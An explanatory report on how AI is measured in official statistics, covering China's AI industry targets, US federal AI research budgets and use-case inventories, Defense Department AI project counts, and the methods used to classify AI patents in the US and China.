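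The same problem affects growth figures. PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth* reports the WTO's finding for the first half of 2025, when trade in other goods grew by less than 4%. Much of the increase surely came from data centres, but if a fifth of the growth in "AI-related" goods came from phones and ordinary office equipment, AI's share would fall from 43% to about 34%. Trade policy may also have contributed, and the WTO said only that it did not explain the whole expansion.

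### China's core industry and its related industries

China publishes totals for an AI industry, although the standard classifications have no such category. The international list of industries has no class for AI because its reviewers proposed, in a 2022 consultation, to treat AI as a technology that existing industries use. A British respondent to that consultation complained that, without such a class, they could not use official statistics to analyse the AI sector. To produce a total, someone therefore has to decide which firms, or which parts of firms, belong to an "AI industry".

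In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set minimum targets for a "core" AI industry and for the "related" industries it would stimulate.

| Target year | Core industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Related yuan per core yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion | 1 trillion | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 400 billion | 5 trillion | 12.5 |
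| 2030 | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 |

Whether a total covers the core industry or the related industries affects its growth rate as well as its level. Between the 2020 and 2025 targets, the core industry grows 2.7-fold and the related industries grow fivefold. Between the 2025 and 2030 targets, the core industry grows 2.5-fold and the related industries only double.

The plan gives no list of industry codes for either total. It describes robots, smart vehicles and AI software as emerging industries, and it also discusses using AI to upgrade manufacturing, farming, logistics and finance. A broad reading of "related industries" could include much of the Chinese economy.

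The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That is three times the plan's target for the year and already above the target for 2030. Some of the excess must reflect real growth, given how fast AI has spread since 2017. But without a fixed list of what counts as core, there is no way to tell how much came from officials counting more kinds of business.

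If the related industries had the same ratio to the core as in the plan's 2025 targets, they would be worth 15 trillion yuan. The 2020 ratio would give 8 trillion. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that "China's AI industry" could be put at 1.2 trillion yuan or more than ten times as much, depending on whether a writer counts the core or the related industries.

### Comparing countries

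The error grows when the figures are used to compare countries. At about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, China's core industry comes to roughly $167 billion, two-thirds of Korinek and McKelvey's $250 billion for the United States. The illustrative 15 trillion yuan comes to about $2.1 trillion, more than eight times the American figure. Neither comparison is sound, because Chinese figures for the size of an industry usually measure sales or output, which include the cost of bought-in parts, while GDP counts only the value each producer adds. The American estimate also covers a sector that the two economists defined for their own purposes.

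The WTO's figures are the easiest to compare, because every country reports the listed goods under shared codes. They show a country's place in the electronics supply chain, so a country that mostly assembles phones may rank high. They exclude a laboratory's sales of model access abroad, because those are exports of services.

The OECD's intensity method is the best available for comparing investment because it treats every country the same way. *Measuring AI investment*, a summary on the OECD's AI site, puts American spending on AI research and development at about 90 billion euros, against roughly 10 billion each for Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States would still lead by this ninefold measure if the coefficients contained large errors, but the order of the other three countries could change. The totals combine public and private money, so they do not show how much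 governments spend.

The SNA line should eventually allow better comparisons between countries, because it starts from a common definition and belongs to accounts that countries already compile in the same way. Its weak point will be how each country separates AI from other software. If one statistical office asks firms to report AI separately and another applies a fixed percentage to all software, their totals will differ even where investment is the same, and readers will have to check the methodological notes to find out why.

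## How much do governments spend on AI, and how many AI systems do they run?

Governments also count their own AI spending and use, which they can do from their own records instead of a survey. The United States publishes an annual total for federal AI research spending and a list of the AI applications that civilian agencies use. Officials still have to decide whether to label each project as AI, and changes in labelling caused some of the largest jumps in the totals.

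### How the federal research budget labels AI

The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) coordinates computing research across federal agencies and publishes an annual supplement to the president's budget that sorts this research by subject. The *Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019), which covered the fiscal year that began in October 2019, was the first to make AI a separate category. A presidential order earlier in 2019 had called for consistent tracking of AI investment. NITRD warned that the figures were not comparable with any earlier report of federal AI spending because the scope was new.

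Agencies now use a federal statute's definition of AI, but it is broad, so how they classify research depends largely on examples that NITRD publishes. Research on general methods of machine vision counts as AI, but research on robots counts as robotics even if the robots use machine vision. Autonomous systems that exist only in software count as AI. Research into attacks that exploit flaws in an AI system's goals also counts as AI, but using AI to support cybersecurity research counts as cybersecurity. Chips optimised for neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI, count as AI, but general research on brain-inspired computing does not. If a project fits several categories, the agency chooses the most specific.

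These rules stop a project from being counted twice in the overall computing total, but they leave a good deal of AI work in other categories. NITRD therefore calculates its AI total by adding "Core AI", which is spending in the AI category, to "AI Crosscut", which is spending on AI work within projects in other categories. If an agency spends $10 million on a warehouse robot, including $2 million on teaching it to recognise parcels, the full $10 million appears under robotics and only the $2 million counts towards the AI total. The agency has to estimate that share itself.

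At first, agencies differed widely in how much of their spending in other computing categories they counted as AI. In the fiscal 2020 request, the National Science Foundation (NSF) counted $242 million of its $1,054 million in those categories. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, requested $954 million in them and counted none of it. Medical researchers were certainly using machine learning on scans and patient records by then, so the zero probably reflects how NIH filled in the form.

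### What moved the totals

The table gives the two amounts in millions of dollars. A "request" is what the president asked Congress for, "enacted" is what Congress approved, and "actual" is the final budget authority.

| Fiscal year | Core AI | AI inside other programmes | Total | Defence included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 request | 654 | 319 | 974 | No |
| 2021 request | 912 | 591 | 1,503 | No |
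| 2023 request | 1,831 | 816 | 2,647 | Yes |
| 2024 enacted | 1,789 | 1,189 | 2,978 | Yes |
| 2024 actual | 2,237 | 1,674 | 3,911 | Yes |
| 2025 request | 1,955 | 1,362 | 3,316 | Yes |
| 2025 estimate | 2,357 | 1,834 | 4,191 | Yes |
| 2026 request | 1,834 | 989 | 2,823 | Yes |

The most visible break in the spending series came when the total began to include defence research. A footnote in the fiscal 2020 supplement says that AI figures for the Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA, were "not publicly available". A few pages later, the supplement says that each "reported no investments for AI", so a reader who missed the footnote could conclude that the military spent nothing on AI.

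NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) was the first to include defence figures, which added $803 million. The new total is just over half again as large as the previous year's request, which left defence out. Without defence, the request grew by 5.9%. The supplement also recalculated fiscal 2021 and 2022 with and without defence, so readers can compare civilian figures from before and after the change. The Census Bureau's business survey had no such link between old and new figures when its question changed.

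The same document gives two explanations for the growth of the whole computing research budget from $7.8 billion to $9.6 billion. In a cover letter to Congress, the White House science adviser presented the extra $1.8 billion as a sign of the administration's commitment to safe machine learning and equity. The budget section attributes it to the Defense Department starting to report AI and DARPA starting to report electronics research. Those two items total about $1.36 billion, so roughly three-quarters of the increase was money that the previous year's request did not include.

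In the fiscal 2023 supplement, NIH counted 17.8% of its research on large-scale data as AI for each of 2021, 2022 and 2023. In NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), the share rose to 40.3% for each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. NIH's other categories also keep fixed percentages within each report, so NIH seems to estimate the AI share once and apply it to three years of budgets.

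NIH reported $980 million of AI inside its other programmes for fiscal 2024. With the percentages from the earlier supplement, the figure would have been about $490 million, and the federal AI total would have been an eighth lower. Some of the increase must be real, because machine learning spread quickly through biology and medicine in those years, but the supplements don't show how much. The fixed percentages also mean that the 41% fall in this part of NIH's AI spending in the 2026 request comes from the 41% cut to the underlying programmes, and is not evidence that NIH planned to move away from AI.

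Fiscal 2024 has three totals. The president requested $3.1 billion, which ExecutiveGov (2024), a trade publication, split into $1.9 billion of core AI and $1.2 billion elsewhere. The enacted figure was a little under $3.0 billion, and the actual figure, published two years later, was $3.9 billion. Emergency and other supplemental funds explain little of the increase from enacted to actual, since they added only $78 million to core AI. NITRD's explanation is that agencies tend to fund more proposals in high-priority fields than they planned. Agencies may also have labelled more of the same money as AI once they knew which projects they had funded.

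The latest figure, the $2.8 billion request for fiscal 2026, is 33% below the estimate for 2025 and 15% below the request for 2025. The comparison with the 2025 request is fairer because requests are usually lower than final spending. The 2026 request appears to cut AI research, but the 33% figure overstates the cut.

Clerical errors also affect the total. The fiscal 2023 supplement describes a $19 million increase at the Department of Veterans Affairs as entirely for AI, including a National AI Institute, but its tables put the department's entire $42 million under communication networks, so that money is missing from the year's AI total. The 2026 supplement lists the department's spending under AI.

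NITRD counts only spending on research and development. Its tables should therefore leave out what an agency spends on a chatbot subscription or on a contractor to run a fraud detector. A 2025 budget law appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. NITRD would include only the part of that money that agencies reported as research and development.

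### The Defense Department's 685 projects

The Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit of the department's AI strategies and inventory. Definitions like this include old technology, such as aircraft maintenance software that diagnoses faults by following rules written by mechanics, an example from GAO's separate audit of AI for weapon systems. GAO classes this software as the oldest type of AI, but it limited most of that audit to machine learning, a narrower category than the department's definition covers.

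Congress told the department to catalogue its AI projects. The first inventory, dated April 2021, listed 685 of them.

| Part of the department | Funded by research accounts | Funded by procurement accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| All | 602 | 83 | 685 |

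The inventory left out classified projects and everything paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, which fund the department's day-to-day running. The Joint AI Center, then the department's AI office, omitted them because it worked from the written justifications that accompany budget requests, and computers could not read the ones for these two categories. The center's officials expected to find more projects in the operations accounts but couldn't estimate how many.

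That gap probably led the inventory to miss mainly AI that the forces were already using, because operations accounts tend to pay for tools in daily use. The finding that 88% of listed projects drew on research accounts therefore reflects the documents searched as much as the maturity of military AI.

Counting projects also does not measure their size. GAO found that the budget documents did not describe each project's AI capability or show how much of its cost was for AI. The department therefore could not identify its total AI funding, or how much of it was for warfighting and how much for logistics or office work.

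The US military also had trouble counting its AI staff. A Navy official told GAO that the military had no occupational series for AI, so personnel systems had no job code for recording these specialists. The Army wanted 500,000 soldiers to be "AI literate" by 2024, meaning that they understood how to use data and bring AI into their units. An "AI workforce" could therefore mean the people who build models or half a million people with some training.

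The department has since worked on both problems. It issued a common AI vocabulary in September 2023, and after a presidential order that October, the White House budget office asked it for a plan to capture its AI investments. GAO closed the related recommendations as implemented. But the law still does not require the department to publish an inventory of its AI uses, and GAO's auditors had to choose their military examples for the 2026 report from a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities. That list is not an update of the earlier count of 685, so the smaller number is not evidence that military AI shrank.

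### Three defence totals for one year

For fiscal 2025, the Defense Department requested about $1.8 billion explicitly for AI. Deltek, which sells market analysis to government contractors, put the AI total in the same request at $20.9 billion in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024). Adding the department's core AI research, DARPA's, and the AI share of the department's other computing research in NITRD's tables gives about $0.85 billion.

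| Fiscal 2025 figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NITRD | $0.85 billion | Research that the department and DARPA labelled as AI (estimate, including $100 million of supplemental funds) |
| Department's request | $1.8 billion | Money requested for AI by name |
| Deltek | $20.9 billion | The whole cost of every research or procurement programme that keywords linked to AI |

Deltek's analysts searched the budget documents for keywords and, when a programme matched, counted all of its money. They had little choice, because the documents do not divide a programme's cost by technology, an obstacle GAO had described two years earlier. If a $300 million missile-defence programme includes $15 million of software that learns to classify radar signals, Deltek's method adds $300 million. A count of money requested for AI by name adds $15 million if the budget lists the software separately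 and nothing if it does not.

The two figures would agree if AI made up about 9% of the cost of the average programme on Deltek's list. That could be about right, since in NITRD's 2025 estimates the department put the AI share of its computing research outside the AI category at about 6%. Neither share applies directly to ships or missiles, but a low percentage is more plausible than one near 100%, so the true amount is probably much closer to $1.8 billion than to $20.9 billion. Deltek compiled the larger figure to help contractors find programmes that might buy AI. It is not an accurate measure of AI spending, and Deltek warns that the sums are not the full AI budget of any part of the department.

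Changes in the Deltek total can be even more misleading than the total itself. It fell by $2.4 billion, or 10%, between fiscal 2023 and 2025, while the number of AI-related programmes rose and many of the ten largest grew. The fall came from one or two big reductions in each part of the department, in programmes such as the Army's missile defence integration, where AI may have been a small component. Military spending on AI itself might have grown over the same period.

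The difference between NITRD's figure and the department's own is harder to explain. The two were close in fiscal 2022, when the department requested $874 million to support AI directly and NITRD's defence figure was $822 million. By 2025 the request had doubled, but the NITRD figure had barely changed. One likely reason is that more of the money now pays for deploying AI, which a research budget excludes.

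### What China's government spends on AI research

China publishes no equivalent of the NITRD tables. The best-known outside estimate comes from *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending: Provisional Findings*, a December 2019 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The paper estimated that the government spent $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018, made up of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion for civilian work and $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for defence.

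The upper end of CSET's estimate is more than four times the lower end because CSET had to assume what share of China's broad research programmes went to AI, and small changes in that share make a large difference when the budgets are large. CSET expressed only low to moderate confidence in the figure of "a few billion dollars", so quoting the midpoint as a measurement would be misleading. It was more confident that Beijing was not spending the tens of billions a year on AI research that some American commentators had suggested.

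Comparisons with the United States are uncertain because both countries' figures are. China's civilian range for 2018 is between 1.7 and 5.9 times the $0.97 billion that civilian US agencies requested for fiscal 2020. But NIH had not yet counted any AI inside its other programmes. By fiscal 2021 it had, and actual US civilian spending came to $1.75 billion, about level with the bottom of the Chinese range. The years don't match, so this doesn't prove parity, but it shows that the size of China's lead, or whether there was one, depended partly on how NIH counted its AI spending. The CSET range for China is also now eight years out of date, and it covers only research funding, not the 1.2 trillion yuan of business that China attributes to its core AI industry.

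### Counting the systems agencies use

The US government's public count of AI systems began with Executive Order 13960, signed in December 2020. The order required civilian agencies to list their AI "use cases" every year and publish the lists where possible. It excluded AI in defence and national security systems, AI research and development, and AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors or map navigation. Congress put the requirement into law in 2022.

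Because the order left out research, these inventories have little overlap with the NITRD budget. The budget covers what agencies spend on developing AI, while the inventories cover the AI they use, so dividing the budget by the number of systems would not give a cost per system.

A use case is also an imprecise unit of counting. GAO's 2026 report examined 13 AI acquisitions, which involved 44 contracts and agreements. One of these, a Department of Homeland Security licence for face-matching software, serves the whole department, including identity checks at airports. An official could reasonably record that as one use or several. The totals therefore depend on how finely each agency divides its work, and agencies need not do this the same way.

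Early totals of US federal AI uses depended heavily on how they were counted. GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had about 1,200 current and planned uses in fiscal 2022, and that most of their inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. The government's consolidated public list for 2023 had about 710. The two totals are not comparable, because GAO collected data directly from agencies and included many uses that were still only planned. The difference does not mean that agencies abandoned 500 AI systems in a year.

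The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tightened the rules in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10. Under the memo, no system was too simple to count as AI, but automation that only follows rules written by people was excluded. The aircraft maintenance software that fits the Defense Department's 2018 definition would not count under the memo's definition. The memo also exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses, and did not apply to national security systems.

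The consolidated list of federal AI uses published in December 2024 contained more than 1,700 entries. GAO's 2026 report cites the federal chief information officer's statement that agencies had more than doubled their use of AI in a year, but the figure that doubled was the number of reported uses. The list grew by about a fifth, to about 2,100, by late January 2025 because further returns came in, not because the government was running more AI.

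Still, much of the growth was real. In July 2025 GAO compared 11 agencies across the two years and found that their reported uses rose from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 to 282, accounting for 46% of the increase. These systems became widely available only after late 2022, so an agency could hardly have been running hundreds of them unnoticed in earlier years. The rest of the increase could be new systems, old systems reported for the first time, or the same work divided into more entries. A list that recorded when each system entered service, and kept that date from year to year, would show more clearly how much of the growth came from new systems.

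Commercial software makes it harder to tell which purchases include AI. GAO describes how the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, bought software for tracking building maintenance and found that the vendor had added a customer-service chatbot the agency had not asked for. An agency can acquire AI this way without deciding to, and the chatbot will be listed in the inventory only if someone notices it. While choosing its 13 cases, GAO also found that a recent AI use, which an agency's own leaders had suggested as a case, was missing from the public inventory.

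### When the definition also triggers safeguards

A wrong label in the federal inventories can change both the total and how an agency must treat the people affected, because OMB attached safeguards to some of the listed uses.

The 2024 memo required agencies to identify "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Agencies had until December 2024 to put protections in place, such as testing in real conditions and assessing the system's likely effects, or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. They placed 227 of the roughly 1,700 uses on the December 2024 list, or about 13%, in these categories.

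In April 2025, under the new administration, OMB replaced that memo with M-25-21, which merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. According to GAO, a use is high-impact when the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights and safety. The new memo gave agencies a year to apply a shorter set of minimum practices, which still included testing and an impact assessment. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies remained exempt from the public inventory.

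Either memo therefore applies two tests in sequence. A system must first count as AI, and its output must then weigh heavily enough in a decision. Consider three ways an agency might handle claims for a disability benefit:

| System | Is it AI under the memos? | Is it high-impact? |
|---|---|---|
| A program applies a fixed formula written by officials and rejects claims below a score | No | The question does not arise |
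| A model trained on past claims scores each new one, and staff normally follow the score | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot summarises the medical file, and a caseworker reads the file and decides | Yes | Probably not |

The formula could be harsher and less accurate than the trained model, yet the memo's safeguards would not apply to it, so a claimant would have to rely on the ordinary law of benefits and appeals. To someone whose claim has failed, the definition is under-inclusive, because the harm is the same whether officials wrote the rules or a model learned them. But OMB's choice is understandable, because trained models fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and a rule covering every formula in government would spread testing and assessment over thousands of ordinary programs.

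The third system is the most open to dispute. Its output is not formally the basis for the decision, but a caseworker with forty files to close in a day may read only the summary. Whether the use is high-impact therefore depends on how staff actually work. The agency judges this itself, and it avoids the extra requirements if it decides the use is not high-impact. The number of high-impact uses in an inventory thus depends partly on agencies' judgements about their own staff. If that number falls after a change of memo, agencies may have stopped risky uses, or they may have moved the same uses out of the category.

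## How many patents and papers are about AI, and which country leads?

Patents are the most common way to count inventions. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time in the country that granted it, and its text is public. Neither the US Patent and Trademark Office nor its Chinese counterpart has an official class for AI, so anyone who wants a total must write a rule for which patents count as AI, and the totals differ widely. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, applied four methods to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. Depending on the method, AI made up between 3% and 17% of the patents granted in 2019.

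### Four ways to find an AI patent

The keyword method searches patent texts for a fixed list of more than 40 terms covering learning algorithms, robotics and older, rule-based AI. "Machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition" account for most of the matches.

The citation method counts a patent as AI if it cites AI research papers as earlier work, whatever words the patent uses. Drug companies account for 17% of the patents found this way, compared with about 1% under the other three methods.

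The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, identifies AI patents using a combination of phrases and the technology codes that patent offices assign. A code for neural networks can be enough to count a patent as AI, while a general computing code counts only if an AI phrase also appears. About 95% of the resulting patents fall in the "physics" section of the classification, which includes computing, because the method filters for that section.

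The Patent Office's researchers trained a machine-learning program on examples of AI and non-AI patents, then used it to score millions of others.

A hypothetical patent covers a hospital monitor that warns of sepsis. It describes "a statistical model fitted to past patients", cites a paper from a machine-learning conference, and has a classification code for medical devices. The citation method would count it as an AI patent, but the keyword search would not. WIPO's method probably wouldn't either, because the patent has neither an AI code nor an AI phrase. The Patent Office's program might or might not count it, depending on how closely the wording resembles the program's training examples.

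| Method | US patents tagged, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2010–2019 | Share with public research support, 2010–2017 | Share held by the top four firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 377% | 33% | 12% |
| Citations to AI science | 178,004 | 91% | 52% | 17% |
| WIPO codes and phrases | 158,652 | 302% | 28% | 16% |
| Patent Office classifier | 595,047 | 107% | 22% | 18% |

Small choices in applying a method also change the count. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (2022), the first version of the study by Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, reported 67,187 keyword patents, about a quarter more than the published version. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) used WIPO's codes and phrases but searched for the phrases only in patent titles. It found 132,000 US patents for 1976 to 2019, fewer than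 Hötte and colleagues found with WIPO's method over a shorter period.

### How much do the lists overlap?

The usual measure of overlap between two lists of patents is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of patents on both lists by the number on at least one. If one method tags 100 patents, another tags 500, and 60 are on both lists, the lists contain 100 + 500 − 60 = 540 different patents, so the overlap is 60 of 540, or 11%. That is low even though the longer list includes 60% of the shorter one. If it included all 100, the overlap would still be only 100 of 500, or 20%.

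The real lists from any two methods overlap by about 20% or less. About 732,000 patents are on at least one list, but only 10,062 (1.37%) are on all four. That share is low partly because the lists differ so much in length. The keyword list is so short that the share could not have exceeded 7.4%. But fewer than one in five keyword patents are on all three of the other lists, so the methods also pick out different kinds of invention.

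### Which findings survive a change of method?

Some findings hold whichever list a researcher uses. AI's share of US patents rose from 1–2% in the 1990s, companies own at least 85% of AI patents, and IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the top five owners. Patents in many other fields cite AI patents, which economists take as a sign that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that changes much of the economy, as electricity did.

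The same few firms lead every list of AI patent owners, but their shares are modest. The top four together hold between 12% and 18% of the patents. Hötte and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's share, and got between 0.007 and 0.014, the same as if 70 to 140 firms held equal shares. They found no consistent rise in concentration over three decades.

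Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, found that the share of US AI patents held by the top 1% of owners rose steadily from the early 1990s to just over 50% in the mid-2010s. This is compatible with a four-firm share that has not been growing, because the top 1% contains more firms as more firms take out patents. The four-firm share is the more relevant measure for a regulator worried about a few very large firms.

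The method matters more for judging whether AI invention is speeding up. The number of AI patents found by keyword grew by 39% in the 2000s and by 377% in the 2010s, while the number on the Patent Office's list grew by 116% and then 107%. An analyst would therefore see a boom using keywords, but steady growth or a slight slowdown using the Patent Office's list. About half of recent AI patents relied on government research support by the citation method, but only about a fifth did by the Patent Office's, so the choice of method could affect the case for funding universities. Hötte and colleagues recommend using several methods. Their data end in 2019, before chatbots changed both what inventors patent and the words they use.

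### Precision and recall

Researchers have people read a sample of patents to judge which list is most accurate, since comparing the lists with one another cannot show this. They then calculate precision, the share of tagged patents that are about AI, and recall, the share of AI patents that the method tags. Low precision is the over-inclusion that troubles legislators, and low recall is under-inclusion.

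Suppose 100 of 1,000 patents are about AI, and a program tags 120 patents as AI, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60 of 120, or 50%, and its recall is 60 of 100, or 60%. It is wrong about 100 patents, 60 that it tagged by mistake and 40 that it missed, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that tagged nothing would also be 90% accurate, so accuracy is a poor test when most patents have nothing to do with AI.

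The two scores also show whether the total is too high. The number of correct tags equals the tagged total times precision, and also the true total times recall, both of which are 60 in the example. If recall is higher than precision, the program overcounts, here by 20%. If the two are equal, the errors cancel and the total is right, even if the list contains many wrong patents.

### How the Patent Office built and revised its list

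The Patent Office counts a patent as AI if it contains at least one of eight technologies: machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, speech, knowledge processing, planning and control, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by trial and selection. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the office's researchers built and later revised the dataset.

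The researchers first collected clear examples of each technology, keeping only documents that turned up in searches of four separate classification systems. They drew counter-examples at random from patents that had no citation link to the clear examples and generally had different classification codes. They then trained a neural network for each technology on the abstracts, the citations and the claims, which define what the owner controls. They ran the networks on more than 13 million patents and published applications, and tagged any document that scored at least 50% for any of the eight technologies.

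IPWatchdog's *USPTO Releases Benchmark Study on the Artificial Intelligence Patent Landscape* (2020) reported that the resulting share of patent applications containing AI had risen from 9% to nearly 16%. To test the classifier, patent examiners who specialise in AI read 368 documents from outside the training examples. Its precision was 40.5%, meaning about six in ten of the patents it tagged were not about AI, and its recall was 37.5%, meaning it missed more than six in ten of those that were. These errors nearly cancel out in a total, so its count should have been about 93% of the true number. The dataset was therefore much better suited to counting AI patents than to deciding whether a particular firm owned any.

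The program's low scores partly reflect how hard these patents are to classify. Even examiners scored just 35% precision and 82% recall on a random sample, presumably against labels settled by a second or third reader. Many patents describe a device that receives a signal, processes it and responds, and specialists find it hard to tell when that becomes AI, particularly in planning and control.

The 2023 revision kept the eight technologies but replaced the part of the program that turns words into numbers with a newer language model. The researchers also added training data: clear examples from 2019 to 2023, and 1,147 documents that graduate students had labelled because an earlier model was unsure about them. For each year, the new version tagged about 50% more documents as AI than the original did. Of the 2.6 million documents from 1976 to 2020 that either version tagged, 55% were tagged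 by only one of them.

The conflicts were not mostly borderline cases. In about 42% of the machine learning conflicts, one version gave the document at least a 90% chance of being AI while the other gave it 10% or less.

Pairolero and colleagues tested the revision by having people read 229 disputed cases from 2019. The revision did better on seven of the eight technologies and worse on AI hardware. For identifying whether a document contained any AI, it had 68% precision and 79% recall, compared with 50% and 21% for the original. Those percentages come from only 30 documents, all chosen because the versions gave different answers, so they do not measure performance on patents in general.

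The new version did worse in a larger check. Three reviewers each read 100 documents that only the new version had tagged, and judged 39% of them to be about AI. Individual reviewers' figures ranged from 20% to 59%. The new version tagged 1.1 million documents that the original left out, so if 39% of those are about AI, it found about 430,000 more AI documents and wrongly tagged about 680,000 others.

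A researcher who joined the original totals to the new ones would therefore see a jump caused by the classifier. The Patent Office published each document's score along with the labels, so users can choose their own cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 93% gives roughly the original totals, though Pairolero and colleagues suggest a cut-off between 81% and 90% for the most realistic total. A cut-off that matches the original total still does not reproduce the original list of patents.

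Even the stricter totals are far above some other widely used counts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown group that estimated China's research spending, finds patents by codes and keywords. It counted just over 10,000 AI patents and about 65,000 applications worldwide in 2020. The Patent Office's original dataset, with a cut-off chosen to balance precision and recall, had nearly 150,000 for the United States alone. Stanford's AI Index, an annual report that journalists and officials often quote, has used the Georgetown data.

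### China grants more patents, but of every kind

Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the Patent Office's labelled examples, then applied it to patents granted by the American and Chinese offices. They report 97% precision and 91% recall, compared with 40.5% and 37.5% for the Patent Office's original classifier. The comparison is unfair because they tested their model on easier examples. They used a fifth of the labelled examples, set aside from training, which the Patent Office's researchers had picked because they were clearly AI or clearly not. The lower scores come from a random sample full of unclear cases. The Patent Office's revised program also scored well on set-aside training data, with 91% precision and 97% recall for language processing.

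Citations provide better evidence for the new classifier. Fang and colleagues defined a core group of patents that both classifiers tagged as AI. Patents tagged only by the new classifier had closer citation links to this core than patents tagged only by the Patent Office's. This suggests that the new list is better than the Patent Office's, but it doesn't show that the list is 97% right. For Chinese patents, the new classifier read English versions of the abstracts and claims. Fang and colleagues checked those results by comparing citations and vocabulary with American AI patents, rather than by having people label Chinese patents.

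The AI Index provides a second set of national totals. China accounted for 97,206 of the 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, according to the index figures in China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* (2026). *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, from CIW, a news site about China, gives the index's per-person and citation figures.

| Measure | China | United States | Leader | Source |
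|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted by the national office, 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 | China | Fang and colleagues |
| AI patents granted by the national office, 2010–2023 | 651,629 | 659,504 | United States, by 1% | Fang and colleagues |
| AI share of all patents the office granted, 2023 | 20.5% | 21.2% | United States, narrowly | Fang and colleagues |
| Share of the world's AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | China | CIW |
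| AI patents per 100,000 people | 7.0 | 4.7 | South Korea, with 14.3 | CIW |
| Share of citations received by AI patents | – | over 50% | United States | CIW |

China clearly leads in annual AI patent grants. Its patent office has granted more AI patents than the American one every year since 2020, and in 2023 it granted 3.8 times as many. Classification errors could account for the 2023 lead only if the classifier's precision on Chinese patents were about a quarter of its precision on American ones. But China's office also granted 3.9 times as many patents of all kinds that year, so AI made up no larger a share of its grants than of the American office's.

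The size of China's lead depends on how AI patents are counted. China has 3.8 times as many as the United States in Fang and colleagues' count, and about six times as many in the AI Index's. The index's American total for 2024 is about 16,000, a third of what Fang and colleagues counted for 2023. A stricter definition of AI probably accounts for some of the difference. Another likely cause is that Fang and colleagues counted by patent office, so a Samsung or Canon patent granted in the United States counts as American. In the data for 1990 to 2019, applicants based in the United States held 62% to 75% of US AI patents, depending on the method.

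### Families and patents abroad

An inventor needs a separate patent in each country where they want protection, so researchers group patents for the same invention into a family and count each family once. China is still far ahead in generative AI when patents are counted this way. According to the National Law Review (2026), WIPO found that inventors in China published more than 43,000 families in 2024 and 2025, more than in the previous ten years combined. *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), by the American law firm Foley & Lardner, reports about 1,185 US families in 2023 and over 4,380 in 2025. If the number grew at a steady rate, the United States had roughly 6,700 in 2024 and 2025 together, less than a sixth of China's total.

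One company's bulk filing can distort a ranking of countries for a given year. Foley & Lardner report that SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, has nearly 3,000 generative AI patent families, almost all of them filed in 2023 and published in 2025. That is about two-thirds of the United States total for 2025.

Filing a patent abroad costs money, so it suggests that the owner expects the invention to be worth something outside the home market. Two weak sources suggest that few AI patent families are filed abroad. Arapacke Law's *AI Patents by Country*, a law firm's guide, says that only about 9% of generative AI families from 2025 were filed in two or more jurisdictions, but gives no source. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, puts the share of Chinese applications filed abroad at under 10%. If the 10% limit also applied to granted patents, fewer than 9,800 of China's 97,206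 in 2024 would have protection abroad. The United States would lead on this measure if more than about 61% of its 16,000 did, which is a high share. Counting only patents with protection abroad would therefore remove most of China's lead, but would not clearly put the United States ahead.

US patents provide another comparison, since the United States is a foreign market for applicants from every other country. Between 1990 and 2019, Chinese applicants held only 1% to 2% of US AI patents under any of the four methods, while Japanese applicants held 8% to 15% and German and South Korean applicants 2% to 5%. China's growth came mostly at the end of that period or later, so these shares are probably out of date.

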